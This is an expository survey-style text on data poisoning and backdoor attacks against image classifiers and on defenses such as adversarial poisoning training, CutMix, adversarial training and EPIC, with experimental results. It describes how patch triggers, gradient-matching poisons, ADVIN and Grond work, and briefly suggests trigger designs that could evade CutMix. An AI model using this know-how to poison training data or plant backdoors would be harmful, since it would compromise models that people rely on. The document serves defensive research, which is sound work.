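Adversarial poisoning training may work less well against attacks that use a trigger. When the defender simulates gradient matching, the surrogate targets are unaltered photographs, so the network never trains on an image with a patch. An ordinary photograph of a bird may be safe because many training images are similar to it, but adding a colored square over 6% of its pixels may leave it with no similar training images.

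## Backdoors opened by a visible patch

The image changes considered so far are mostly small and spread over every pixel. A visible patch changes only a few pixels, but it can change them completely. The perturbation bound $\varepsilon$ then gives way to a limit on the number of altered pixels,

$$\lVert x' - x \rVert_0 \le k,$$

where the norm counts the pixels that differ, and these pixels must form a small rectangle. With $k = 16$, a 4×4 patch covers 1.6% of a CIFAR-10 image, and each of its 48 color values can be anything from 0 to 255.

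This makes the worst patch hard to find. When every pixel may change only a little, the gradient shows which way to move each value, and a few short steps often get close to the worst permitted change. But a gradient is reliable only near the point where it is computed, and the worst patch may look nothing like the starting patch. The gradient also gives no direct help with position. A 4×4 patch fits into a 32×32 image in 29 × 29 = 841 places, and the worst pattern may differ from one place to the next.

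### Sampled and optimized patches

Geiping and colleagues tested two triggers. One is a checkerboard of random noise, in which each color value is either 0 or 255. The other is a shrunken Firefox logo, which looks more like something that might appear in a photograph. The attacker stamps the trigger into the lower right corner of 2,500 training images, or 5% of CIFAR-10. These images all come from the adversarial class and keep their correct labels, so in the running example half the dogs carry the patch. After training, the researchers stamp the same patch on 1,000 test images of another class and count how many the network calls dogs.

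The defender doesn't know the trigger, so they have to invent patches to train on. The simplest method draws random noise in a rectangle with sides of 3 to 12 pixels, at a random position. The training program stamps these patterns on images from randomly chosen pairs of classes. If the same pattern appears on dogs labeled "dog" and on birds labeled "bird", it doesn't help tell the two apart, so the network should learn to ignore it. The researchers also tried larger noise patches, with sides of 8 to 28 pixels, patches optimized by gradient matching in each batch, and 16×16 pieces cut from other training images.

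| Patches used in training | Success, checkerboard | Success, logo | Clean accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.9% | 79.7% | 92% | 17 min |
| Random noise | 29.8% | 66.1% | 92% | 20 min |
| Large random noise | 33.9% | 54.5% | 89% | 20 min |
| Optimized | 62.7% | 79.9% | 92% | 6 h |
| Cut from other images | 25.8% | 25.6% | 91% | 17 min |

Three defenses that filter out suspicious training images did little here, leaving success rates between 69% and 87%.

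Noise patches protect mainly against noise triggers. They cut the checkerboard's success rate by more than half but barely reduced the logo's. Making them larger helped somewhat against the logo but lowered clean accuracy by about three points. Image patches, which are pieces of other images, worked equally well against both triggers. Geiping and colleagues describe noise patches as the best defense against the checkerboard, but in their results image patches did slightly better, by less than the margin of error. Image patches are therefore the better choice for a defender who doesn't know the trigger.

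The second finding is harder to reconcile with the theory behind the defense. Optimizing the simulated patch had almost no effect, even though it is the closest analogue of what the defense does against targeted poisons. Geiping and colleagues suggest that gradient matching may be the wrong objective for a patch, that the optimization settings may be unsuitable, or that the program should also search over position and shape. Trying all 841 positions in every batch is impractical, because at the pace of their own runs it would take about 200 days for one network.

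The settings look doubtful because the program updates each patch only five times, with a step size of 0.01. If that step applies to pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, each value can change by only about 0.05 in total, or about 13 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. A patch attack can change pixels completely, so the experiment probably didn't test anything close to the worst patch.

The experiment was also small. The 62.7% average has a standard error of 12.3 points, so it can come from at most 16 trials. With 20, the standard error would be smaller even if every trial's success rate were either 0% or 100%. Still, the logo's success rate was the same with optimized patches as with none, so there is no sign of a benefit that a larger sample might confirm.

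### Are the known augmentations special cases?

Pasting in pieces of other images is a form of CutMix, a type of data augmentation. Data augmentations are random changes that developers make to training images to improve accuracy. *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff* (Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues, 2020) had already proposed CutMix and two related augmentations, mixup and cutout, as defenses against poisoning. Several of the same researchers then worked on adversarial poisoning training, and Geiping and colleagues argue that these earlier defenses are special cases of it.

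Take two training images $x_i$ and $x_j$ with labels $y_i$ and $y_j$, written as vectors with a 1 for the right class. *Mixup* averages both the images and the labels:

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)\, x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)\, y_j$$

*CutMix* pastes a rectangle from the second image onto the first, at the same position. The mask $M$ is 0 inside the rectangle and 1 outside it, and $\lambda$ is the share of the picture that still belongs to the first image:

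$$\tilde{x} = M \odot x_i + (1-M) \odot x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)\, y_j$$

*Cutout* blanks the rectangle and keeps the label:

$$\tilde{x} = M \odot x_i, \qquad \tilde{y} = y_i$$

Mixup, CutMix and cutout each have a matching attack. An attacker can watermark a dog picture with a faint copy of the target bird, as Shafahi and colleagues did to strengthen their poisons. This combines the images as mixup does, with $1-\lambda$ as the watermark's opacity, but doesn't mix the labels. Stamping a patch cut from a photograph changes the image as CutMix does, again without mixing the labels, and stamping a plain gray patch is the same as cutout.

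The trouble is with the labels. The algorithm for adversarial poisoning training gives every image in the batch its original label, whereas mixup and CutMix blend them. For cross-entropy loss, which is linear in the label, the two versions minimize

$$\underbrace{L(\theta, \tilde{x}, y_i)}_{\text{unchanged label}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \underbrace{\lambda L(\theta, \tilde{x}, y_i) + (1-\lambda) L(\theta, \tilde{x}, y_j)}_{\text{blended label}}$$

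Suppose the program pastes a 16×16 piece of a bird onto a dog picture, covering a quarter of it. The unchanged label trains the network to ignore the piece and answer "dog" with certainty. The blended label trains it to weigh the piece by its size and answer 75% dog and 25% bird. If the network already gives these probabilities, the blended label produces no gradient, while the unchanged label still pushes it toward "dog".

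Cutout passes this test because it never changes the label, but Mixup and CutMix fail it. According to the paper's appendix, the method reduces exactly to CutMix only after the labels are adjusted to account for what the pasted pieces show. The methods are still related, and the relationship may be useful for inventing new augmentations. But the best result in the patch experiments is better evidence for CutMix than for adversarial poisoning training, because it comes from CutMix itself, an existing augmentation that has a label rule the general algorithm lacks and doesn't involve crafting poisons.

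### Why CutMix works on patches and mixup may not

Borgnia and colleagues tested both on 4×4 patches in CIFAR-10. When the attacker stamped every image of one class, the backdoor succeeded on 100% of triggered images without a defense, 100% with mixup and 36% with CutMix. These averages come from only four runs. Borgnia, Geiping and colleagues (2021), in *DP-InstaHide*, an extended version of the work, repeated the test with 20 runs:

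| Share of the class with the patch | No defense | Mixup | CutMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (5,000 images) | 98.3% | 99.8% | 14.1% |
| 10% (500 images) | 45.6% | 23.9% | 7.0% |

The blended labels help explain mixup's failure in the upper row. If every dog image carries the trigger, a mixture of 60% dog and 40% bird shows the trigger at 60% opacity and is labeled 60% dog. The two numbers match for every mixture, so a network could get the dog share of every label right just by measuring how strongly the trigger shows. Training with mixup doesn't require it to learn anything else about dogs. When only a tenth of the dog images carry the trigger, the network has to recognize the other dogs by their appearance, and mixup helps somewhat.

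CutMix breaks the link between trigger and label. If a 16×16 box is centered on a uniformly random point in the image and cut off at the edges, it covers the lower right 4×4 corner one time in 16. If the program pairs every image with another, and we ignore random cropping and flipping, about 156 of 2,500 triggered dogs lose their trigger in each pass through the data, but their labels remain mostly "dog". Another 156 or so pass the trigger on to a different picture, usually of another class. If that picture shows a bird, it now has the trigger in its corner and a label that is, on average, 86% "bird". The defender thus creates counterexamples to the attacker's trigger without knowing it exists.

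Both papers attribute CutMix's success to the first effect, the trigger's disappearance from some images of the poisoned class, and the accuracy figures support this explanation. With all the dogs patched, clean accuracy in Borgnia and colleagues' 20-run test fell from about 94% to 85.0%, close to what we would expect if the network had stopped recognizing unpatched dogs, which make up a tenth of the test set. With CutMix, clean accuracy was 94.2%, so the network must have learned what dogs look like.

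A later defense, *Filter, Obstruct and Dilute* (2025), relies on the second effect, using mixup to spread possible triggers over images of all classes. It protects semi-supervised training, in which most images have no labels and the training program has to guess them. But its other two components, a blurring filter and a different training loss, had already cut attack success from 90% to 1%. Mixup mainly restored the clean accuracy lost to those components, so the result provides little evidence of how much mixup protects by itself.

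Augmentations can also fail when they don't resemble the trigger. *Neural Attention Distillation* (2021) used them to remove existing backdoors from networks. Blanking a 3×3 square in each training image reduced the success rate of BadNets, the original stamped-patch attack, from 100% to 28.2%, but another trigger, Trojan, still succeeded 50.2% of the time. With Mixup, the rates were 68.2% for BadNets and 96.2% for Trojan. The paper concludes that augmentation works only when the changed images look like the trigger, which matches the results for noise patches and the logo.

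### A trigger that works one time in four

CutMix lowers clean accuracy by about half a point in Geiping and colleagues' test and takes no extra time, so there is little reason not to use it. But the attack still succeeds 25% of the time, which is too often for anyone who has to rely on the defense. Ordinary mistakes would give a random image the adversarial label only about 1% of the time, so the trigger makes that label roughly 25 times as likely.

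An attacker can also often try again. With CutMix in place, someone who can submit one photograph after another to an automated check needs four attempts on average, if the attempts are independent. Without it, they would need between one and two using the checkerboard. CutMix slows this attacker down but doesn't stop them. It is more useful where a failed attempt has consequences for the attacker, for instance because a person looks at every rejected picture.

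Some backdoors were also stronger than the average. If the standard errors of just under 4 points come from 20 trials, the success rates varied so much that at least one backdoor must have worked on more than a third of the triggered images. As with targeted poisons, an attacker could try several triggers on a surrogate and keep the best. Geiping and colleagues used only a random checkerboard and one logo, always in the same corner, and didn't let the attacker design the trigger to survive CutMix. An obvious trigger to try would be a pattern repeated in all four corners, since one pasted rectangle seldom covers every copy.

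### Newer backdoors

CutMix did much worse in *Defending against Backdoor Attacks via Module Switching* (Li, Arora and colleagues, 2025), where it was a baseline for the paper's own defense, which swaps parts between several networks. The attackers had poisoned 5% of CIFAR-10, and the networks were vision transformers, a newer design than ResNet-18.

| Attack | No defense | CutMix |
|---|---|---|
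| BadNets (stamped patch) | 96.3% | 87.1% |
| PhysicalBA (object as trigger) | 89.4% | 64.9% |
| WaNet (slight warping of the image) | 84.7% | 70.6% |
| BATT (another digital trigger) | 99.9% | 99.9% |

The stamped patch was tested under different conditions from the earlier experiments, which may be why the results seem to conflict. Li and colleagues fine-tuned their networks for ten passes, whereas Borgnia and colleagues trained theirs from scratch. The attackers also changed the labels of the poisoned images, which probably ties the trigger to the adversarial label more strongly than a clean-label attack does. The network was different too, and the test doesn't separate the effects of these changes, so it doesn't show why CutMix did so badly. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that the earlier ones carry over to other setups.

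The weak results for the other triggers are less surprising. Cutting out a rectangle can remove a whole patch, but it leaves most of a warped image warped. Abbasi and colleagues note in their survey that many established defenses work against a reusable patch but are less effective when the attacker computes a different trigger for each image. CutMix may have the same weakness, because a trigger that depends on one picture's content may not work as a counterexample when pasted onto another.

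Researchers have been slow to move on from simple tests. Of the 183 backdoor defenses that Abad and colleagues reviewed, over 73% had been tested on CIFAR-10 or MNIST, an even simpler set of handwritten digits, and only about 20% on the much larger ImageNet-1K. Most tests used simple, visible patches. *Beyond Small Patches* (2026) considers large, blended and scattered triggers as well as small ones, but its defense cleans the images submitted to a trained model and does not change the training.

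## Ordinary adversarial training and poisons prepared in advance

Adversarial poisoning training is closely related to two other methods. Ordinary adversarial training alters each image to make that image harder to classify, without trying to change how the model classifies any other image. The second method crafts the simulated poisons once, before training begins, and uses them as extra training data.

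Ordinary adversarial training can stop a poisoner even without surrogate targets. In feature collision, the attacker has to alter a dog picture so that its features are close to those of the target bird. If no change within $\varepsilon$ makes the network classify the dog as a bird, the attacker probably can't bring the features that close. The defender doesn't need to know the attacker's recipe or target, but the network also has to resist many changes that no poisoner would use.

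A linear classifier shows why this costs accuracy. Suppose it tells dogs from birds by a weighted sum of pixel values, with weight $w_i$ on pixel $i$. On average, the two classes lie a distance $\mu_i$ on either side of a midpoint, and each weight has the sign that fits. The average margin by which the classifier gets an image right is then $\sum_i |w_i|\mu_i$. The worst permitted change moves every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the wrong direction, which leaves

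$$\sum_i |w_i|\,(\mu_i - \varepsilon)$$

A pixel with $\mu_i = 10$ helps separate the classes, even at $\varepsilon = 8$. At $\varepsilon = 16$ it lowers the worst-case margin, so training pushes its weight toward zero. Real networks aren't linear, but they probably lose faint, useful cues in a similar way.

### Both methods against Bullseye Polytope

Geiping and colleagues compared the two methods in the transfer setting, against 500 Bullseye Polytope poisons with $\varepsilon = 16$:

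| Defense | Poison success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 92.0% |
| Ordinary adversarial training, $\varepsilon = 8$ | 5% | 77.8% |
| Ordinary adversarial training, $\varepsilon = 16$ | 5% | 59.0% |
| Adversarial poisoning training, $s = 0.75$ | 10% | 88.6% |

With 20 trials per row, 5% and 10% are one success and two successes, which is too small a difference to show which method protects better. Ordinary adversarial training is clearly less accurate, though. At $\varepsilon = 8$, it misclassifies about 22% of clean images, compared with 11% for adversarial poisoning training. The training times were nearly the same.

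Ordinary adversarial training worked here with a bound of 8, half the attacker's. Doubling it to 16 lowered accuracy by another 19 points without stopping more attacks. One possible reason is that a poison has to land close to one particular bird, which it may be unable to do even when it can cross the boundary between the classes.

Against gradient matching in training from scratch, Geiping and colleagues again found that their method protected the model with much less loss of accuracy than ordinary adversarial training. In theory, too, gradient matching is harder for ordinary adversarial training to defend against, because the poisons don't have to resemble the target. Keeping dog images away from bird images in feature space therefore doesn't address the attack directly.

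### Attacks on overall accuracy

Ordinary adversarial training suits availability attacks better. Geiping and colleagues point to work by Tao, Feng and others from 2021, *Better Safe Than Sorry*, which uses it for this purpose. A short argument shows why it should help. Suppose the attacker replaces each training image $x_i$ with $x_i'$, changing no pixel by more than $\varepsilon$ and leaving the labels correct. The original image then lies within $\varepsilon$ of the poisoned one, so it is among the changes that the defender's inner maximization considers:

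$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(\theta, x_i, y_i) \;\le\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\; \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x_i' + \delta,\, y_i)$$

The right-hand side is the loss that ordinary adversarial training minimizes on the poisoned data. If the defender makes this loss small, the loss on the original images is small too, even though the defender has never seen them.

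The inequality doesn't guarantee that the right-hand side will be small, and it fails if the attacker's bound exceeds the defender's. It also concerns an average over training images, which doesn't cover the error that a targeted attack tries to cause on one image outside the training set.

*Fooling Adversarial Training with Inducing Noise* (Wang, Wang and Wang, 2021) presents ADVIN, a method for making poisons intended to defeat adversarial training. ADVIN assigns each class a fixed wrong class, such as "bird" for all dogs. It changes the dog pictures until a source network classifies them as birds, adversarially trains that network to keep giving the wrong answer, and repeats both steps until 99% of the poisons succeed. The published pictures keep their correct labels, so a model trained on them learns to associate birdlike features with the label "dog" and then misclassifies real birds.

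To work against adversarial training, the poisons must be made with a source network that was itself adversarially trained, because poisons from an ordinary network rely on the faint cues that adversarial training discards. The wrong class must also be the same for every image of a given class. When Wang and colleagues chose the wrong class at random for each image, the attack failed.

They measured clean accuracy and *robust accuracy*, which is accuracy when somebody also attacks the test images. These are the results for adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10:

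| Training data | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 85.1% | 51.7% |
| Error-minimizing noise | 73.4% | 13.3% |
| Adversarial-example noise | 78.8% | 47.9% |
| ADVIN | 56.5% | 0.57% |

The middle rows show earlier poisons designed to disrupt ordinary training. Adversarial training recovers most of the clean accuracy, but the error-minimizing noise still seriously reduces robust accuracy.

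Wang and colleagues used $\varepsilon = 32$, which they call relatively large. Their result doesn't contradict the inequality if the victim trained with a smaller bound, as defenders usually do. A defender could train at 32, but Geiping and colleagues' network had already dropped to 59% accuracy at 16. The later attack in *Is Adversarial Training Really a Silver Bullet for Mitigating Data Poisoning?* was also designed to defeat adversarial training, and it did. So the defense makes availability attacks harder, but an attacker who plans for it can still do a lot of harm.

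### Which perturbations help against backdoors

How well ordinary adversarial training works against backdoors depends on how the defender alters the training images. Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, compared changes to pixel values with *spatial* changes, which warp the image by shifting pixels slightly. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with one of two triggers, either a stamped 3×3 patch or a faint Hello Kitty picture blended into the whole image.

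| Trigger | Changes used in training | Poison success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | None | 100% | 94.8% |
| Patch | Pixel values, $\varepsilon = 12$ | 100% | about 80% |
| Patch | Pixel values, $\varepsilon = 16$ | close to 0% | about 70% |
| Patch | Spatial | 3.0% | 84.2% |
| Blended picture | None | 98.5% | 94.5% |
| Blended picture | Pixel values, $\varepsilon = 4$ | 4.6% | 87.2% |

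Spatial changes did little against the blended picture, which still succeeded about 80% of the time. Gao and colleagues suggest that warping distorts a small patch enough to stop it from working as a trigger. Warping would do less to a pattern that covers the whole image, while small changes to pixel values can cancel a faint pattern.

At low bounds, training on pixel changes made patch backdoors stronger, which had led earlier researchers to conclude that adversarial training increases vulnerability to backdoors. Gao and colleagues found that the effect reverses at larger bounds. The linear example suggests a reason for both results. A patch can change a pixel by far more than 12, so it survives when training discards fainter cues, and the network may come to rely on it more. This helps the attacker until the permitted changes are large enough to disrupt the patch too.

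The changes also have to be adversarial. With random warping that lowered clean accuracy to about 84%, the same level as spatial adversarial training, the patch still succeeded 45% of the time.

Since a defender doesn't know the trigger, Gao and colleagues combined spatial changes with pixel changes at $\varepsilon = 2$. On CIFAR-10, this brought the success rates of all seven backdoors they tried below 6%, with an average of 2.4%. One of them puts its trigger in all four corners, a pattern that CutMix might miss, and it succeeded only 0.2% of the time. But clean accuracy fell from 94.4% to 81.6%. On CIFAR-100, it fell by almost 20 points, and one blended trigger still worked 23% of the time. With CutMix, Geiping and colleagues' patch backdoors still succeeded about 25% of the time, but accuracy fell by only half a point. The attacks differed, so the success rates aren't directly comparable,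 but Gao and colleagues' defense lowered accuracy far more.

Gao and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack modeled on Sleeper Agent, using a surrogate that they retrained adversarially. It never exceeded 3% success against pixel-value training at $\varepsilon = 8$. This is encouraging, but their version reached only 49% against an undefended network with 500 poisons at $\varepsilon = 16$, whereas Souri and colleagues reported 85% with the same budget and bound for triggers on a single source class. A stronger version might do better, and Gao and colleagues didn't test the attack against the combined defense.

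All these defenses assume that the user runs the training. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, introduced Grond, a backdoor for an attacker who both poisons the data and trains the model before handing it over. Its trigger is a faint perturbation that changes each pixel value by at most 8 and is computed to push images toward the attacker's class. The trigger succeeded on 98% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 1.3% for random noise of the same strength. A user who receives the finished network cannot simulate poisons during its training and would have to repair or retrain it.

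### High training error as a warning

Adversarial training might reveal a backdoor even when it fails to prevent one. Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, prove a result of this kind for two-class problems with mislabeled poisons. The learner minimizes the *worst-case error*, which is the share of training images that a classifier gets wrong when somebody applies the most damaging permitted trigger to each. Then one of two things happens:

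- The error is low. With enough data, the classifier will also resist the permitted triggers on new images, so the backdoor doesn't work.
- The error stays high. Since the theorem assumes that the true classifier withstands every permitted trigger, clean data would have allowed a low error. The learner can conclude that somebody has corrupted the dataset, and reject it.

The assumptions are strong. The learner must know the set of possible triggers and find the classifier with the lowest worst-case error, which nobody knows how to do efficiently for deep networks. The set of possible classifiers must also be simple enough, in a technical sense, for results on the training set to carry over to new data.

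Manoj and Blum tested the idea on MNIST anyway, using a faint "X" in the corner as the trigger. Without a defense, the backdoor succeeded essentially every time once 5% of the training images were poisoned. With adversarial training, the backdoor's success rate stayed at or below 6% whichever target class the attacker chose, even when 30% of the images were poisoned.

The worst-case training error also rose with the share of poisons, and simple arithmetic explains how much. A network that resists the trigger gives a mislabeled poison its true class, which counts as an error. If $\alpha$ is the share of poisons and $\rho$ the worst-case error on clean data, the total should be about

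$$\alpha + (1 - \alpha)\rho$$

With $\rho = 0.09$, the error measured on clean data, this gives errors of 0.14, 0.23, 0.27 and 0.36 for poison shares of 5%, 15%, 20% and 30%. For one choice of the attacker's class, the measured errors were 0.13, 0.24, 0.27 and 0.41.

The warning is of little use against the attacks in the earlier sections. By the same formula, a budget of 1% would raise the error from 0.09 to about 0.10, which is within the sampling error of their estimate. Clean-label poisons might not raise it at all, since a network that classifies them correctly makes no error on them. On harder datasets, the worst-case error is high even without poison, so the defender wouldn't know what level to expect. Manoj and Blum leave open how well adversarial training detects backdoors in deep learning generally.

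### Training on the attacker's own tool

Simulated poisons are easiest to prepare in advance when the attacker's tool is public. *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) studies such a case, with the usual roles reversed. The poisoners are ordinary people who want privacy, and the defender is a company that collects their photographs to build a face-recognition system, so a successful defense harms their privacy.

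Fawkes and LowKey are tools people use to alter photographs of themselves before posting them. The alterations are hard to see, but they move the photographs away from the person's real face in feature space. If a company builds a facial recognition system from these photographs, the system should fail to recognize the person in an unaltered picture from a security camera. Fawkes had more than 500,000 downloads by April 2021.

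The researchers used over 50,000 pictures of 530 celebrities. In each of 20 runs, one person altered all of their training pictures, and the system then tried to recognize that person in unaltered ones. It compared each new picture with the stored pictures and chose the person whose features were closest. The tools worked well against an undefended system, with error rates of 55% to 77%, compared with 8% for people who hadn't altered their pictures.

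To overcome the tools, the researchers ran them on pictures of 265 other people and trained the feature extractor on both versions with the correct names. If $a(x)$ is the altered version of picture $x$, the extractor and a temporary last layer minimize

$$\sum_i \Big[ L(\theta, x_i, y_i) + L(\theta, a(x_i), y_i) \Big]$$

This resembles the objective of adversarial poisoning training. The altered picture is the simulated poison, and the clean picture of the same person serves as the surrogate target. But $a(x)$ doesn't depend on $\theta$, so the trainer computes each poison only once, even as the network changes. Geiping and colleagues therefore describe this method as an offline approximation of their own objective. The training took only 500 updates with batches of 32, but it required pictures known to be clean, which adversarial poisoning training does not.

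Afterwards, the system recognized people who had used Fawkes or LowKey as reliably as everyone else. The same extractor worked against both tools on a second dataset of 150 celebrities that it hadn't trained on. The method worked even when the company trained a last layer on top of the features, a setup in which the tools had caused errors at least 93% of the time.

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues explain that this task is easier than adversarial training because the attacker has already committed to an alteration and can't respond to the new network. The network was also trained on every tool in the test, so the result doesn't show how well it would handle unfamiliar ones. A related experiment suggests that training on one tool can carry over unevenly to another. A network trained to spot Fawkes pictures also recognized 99.8% of LowKey pictures, but one trained on LowKey caught only 44% of Fawkes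 pictures.

### Who moves last

The study's broader argument is about timing. Once someone has posted an altered photograph and a company has copied it, the alteration can't change, but the company can keep trying new training methods. Let $X'$ be the collected photographs, $t_0$ the date of collection, and $\text{train}_t$ a training method available at a later time $t$. The protection that lasts is only

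$$\min_{t \ge t_0}\; \text{error}\big(\text{train}_t(X')\big)$$

The user stays protected only if every method the company tries in the future fails. Faces change slowly, so old pictures remain useful for years. The company can even ignore all pictures posted after a new privacy tool appears and use the ones it already has. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude that there can be no arms race between users and companies, and that people who want protection need laws against invasive face recognition.

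A company might not even have to study the tools. The first version of Fawkes, from July 2020, failed against almost every feature extractor the researchers tried. A version from April 2021 caused a 100% error rate in the extractor it was designed against, but failed against MagFace, a newer extractor. When a user had altered half of their pictures with the 2020 version and half with the 2021 version, the error rate in the targeted extractor was only 6%. LowKey worked against MagFace, but caused an error rate of only 16% in a system the researchers built from OpenAI's CLIP model.

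These examples support the argument less well than the paper suggests. MagFace came out a month before the second version of Fawkes, and CLIP came out in the same month as LowKey. The failures therefore show that the alterations don't carry over well to unfamiliar models, old or new. A separate experiment with test-time attacks is better evidence about the effect of time. The researchers altered ordinary photographs to fool four models from 2015 or earlier. A model from December 2015 had the right answer among its top five guesses for 36% of the altered images, compared with 86% for a model from October 2020.

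The argument also applies to ADVIN, which Wang and colleagues recommend for keeping personal photographs out of training. Defeating today's adversarial training doesn't protect a photograph from training methods developed over the next ten years.

A company defending against malicious poisoners gains much less from training after the attacker has finished. The attacker has no reason to publish the tool, so the company has to guess how the poison was made. The attacker also doesn't need the poison to work forever. One successful attack on a deployed model may be enough, and a better training method discovered a year later won't undo it.

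## Clean accuracy, training time and cheaper defenses

Simulating gradient matching during training increased the time Geiping and colleagues needed to train a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from 16 minutes to 4 hours and 14 minutes, and it made the model less accurate. Several later defenses aim for the same protection in much less time.

### Where the time goes

An ordinary training update starts with a forward pass, which computes the network's predictions and the loss. The backward pass then works back through the same calculations to find the gradient of the loss with respect to $\theta$. As a rule of thumb, the backward pass takes twice as long as the forward pass, so an update takes three units of time, where one unit is the time for a forward pass over the whole batch.

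A crafting step also begins with a forward and a backward pass, because gradient matching compares gradients and the program needs the poisons' gradient to evaluate the objective. The program then has to find out how the objective $\mathcal{B}$ depends on each pixel:

$$\nabla_{\delta}\; \mathcal{B}\big(\nabla_\theta L(\theta,\, x + \delta,\, y)\big)$$

Since the objective contains a gradient, the program has to work back through both of the passes that produced that gradient. By the same rule of thumb this adds six units, for a total of nine. There are five crafting steps per batch, and at $s = 0.75$ they involve three quarters of the images. The program also computes one gradient for the surrogate targets and makes the actual update, so compared with ordinary training a batch costs about

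$$\frac{5 \cdot 9 \cdot 0.75 + 3 \cdot 0.25 + 3}{3} = 12.5$$

times as much. The measured factor was 16 for Geiping and colleagues and about 10 for Yang and colleagues, who used a newer graphics card.

Feature-based recipes take less time to simulate because their objectives contain no gradient. In the fine-tuning setting, Geiping and colleagues needed one hour to simulate Bullseye Polytope and 4 hours and 20 minutes to simulate gradient matching. Their timings aren't very precise, though. Simulating gradient matching took only 1 hour and 10 minutes in the MetaPoison test, which used no random cropping or flipping, and they mention that their machines differed.

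The slow training is also one reason the tests are small. An adaptive attacker has to train a defended surrogate before the victim trains, so one trial from scratch takes about eight hours and a set of 20 takes 160 hours.

### What happens to clean accuracy

The first row of this table comes from Geiping and colleagues, the second and fourth from Yang and colleagues, and the third from Liu and colleagues, who didn't report a time for undefended training.

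| Test | Accuracy, undefended | Accuracy, defended | Time, undefended | Time, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 40 passes, $s = 0.75$ | 92.0% | 88.3% | 0:16 | 4:14 |
| CIFAR-10, 40 passes, $s = 0.75$ | 92.5% | 88.0% | 0:15 | 2:26 |
| CIFAR-10, 80 passes, $s = 0.75$ | 93.5% | 91.3% | – | 4:30 |
| TinyImageNet, $s = 0.5$ | 61.8% | 53.5% | 1 hour | 7 hours |

The defended CIFAR-10 networks lost two to four and a half points of accuracy, which means they made between 34% and 60% more errors. Longer training seems to help, since the accuracy loss was smallest after 80 passes. Random cropping and flipping probably help too. In the MetaPoison test, which used neither, accuracy fell from 86.1% to 78.4% when the defender simulated gradient matching.

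These comparisons hold the number of passes fixed, which makes the defense look better than it would if training time were fixed instead. A developer with two and a half hours could train an ordinary network for more passes. Yang and colleagues trained one for 200 passes in 1 hour and 18 minutes, and it reached 94.95% accuracy, seven points more than the defended network reached in almost twice the time.

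The TinyImageNet result is the most worrying for anyone with a larger dataset. The network loses more than eight points of accuracy, even though the simulation is a poor imitation of an attack whose poisons all come from one class. TinyImageNet has 200 classes, so a batch of 128 contains less than one image of each on average, and even the most common label among the simulated poisons will appear only a few times.

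### Choosing the split probability

A defender can recover some accuracy by simulating fewer poisons. The table gives the poison success rate at different values of $s$, with clean accuracy in brackets. The columns come, in order, from Yang and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, and Geiping and colleagues.

| Split probability | Gradient matching, $\varepsilon = 8$, 40 passes | Gradient matching, $\varepsilon = 16$, 80 passes | Bullseye Polytope, transfer, $\varepsilon = 16$ |
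|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 25% (92.5%) | 75% (93.5%) | 100% (92.0%) |
| 0.25 | 4% (91.5%) | 15% (93.3%) | 90% (91.2%) |
| 0.5 | 1% (90.7%) | 10% (92.8%) | 70% (89.8%) |
| 0.75 | 0% (88.0%) | 0% (91.3%) | 10% (88.6%) |

At $s = 0.25$, the defense stops about four fifths of gradient matching attacks and lowers accuracy by a point or less. Raising $s$ from 0.5 to 0.75 lowers accuracy by another 1.5 to 2.7 points, but it stopped only one more attack out of 100 in one test and two more out of 20 in another. Both differences could be due to chance.

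In the transfer setting the pattern reverses, and anything below 0.75 is nearly useless. This is probably because most of the poisons contribute to the attack there, whereas few do in training from scratch. A defense that disables most of 500 poisons may still leave enough for the attack to succeed.

Lowering $s$ saves less time than the drop in the number of poisons would suggest. Training with $s = 0.25$ requires crafting a third as many poisons as training with $s = 0.75$, but it still took Yang and colleagues 1 hour and 53 minutes.

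### EPIC: dropping isolated images

Yang and colleagues' own defense, EPIC, relies on the finding that only a few poisons are effective when a model is trained from scratch. An effective poison might start as a dog picture with a gradient like those of other dogs, and during training its gradient moves toward that of the target. Each effective poison starts from a different picture and takes a different path, so for a while its gradient resembles neither those of the other dogs nor those of the other poisons. EPIC looks for images isolated in this way and drops them.

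To find them, the program picks a set $S$ of $k$ representative images in each class, called medoids, so that every image in the class $V$ has a medoid with a similar gradient:

$$\min_{S \subseteq V,\; |S| \le k}\; \sum_{i \in V}\, \min_{j \in S}\, \lVert g_i - g_j \rVert$$

Here $g_i$ is the gradient for image $i$. The program assigns every image to its nearest medoid and drops each medoid that has no other image assigned to it. Suppose four images have gradients 0, 1, 2 and 10 on a line. With $k = 2$, the best medoids are 1 and 10. The images at 0 and 2 go to the first medoid and none go to the second, so the program drops the image at 10. With $k = 3$, one of the other three images also ends up alone, so the program drops it too. A larger $k$ therefore removes more poisons but also more good data.

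EPIC compares gradients with respect to the last layer's input, because comparing exact gradients for all layers would take too much computation. Computing these gradients takes little more work than computing the loss. EPIC trains normally for the first 10 to 30 passes, because the poisons become isolated only after some training, and then searches for isolated examples every few passes.

On the 100 poisoned datasets with $\varepsilon = 8$, the mildest version of EPIC, with medoids making up 10% of the data, let 2.7% of attacks through, had 90.9% accuracy and took 22 minutes. Adversarial poisoning training at $s = 0.5$ had nearly the same accuracy and let 1% through, but took more than two hours. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that it balances protection and accuracy as well as EPIC does. On TinyImageNet, EPIC had 57.5% accuracy, four points more than adversarial poisoning training, and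 took one hour instead of seven.

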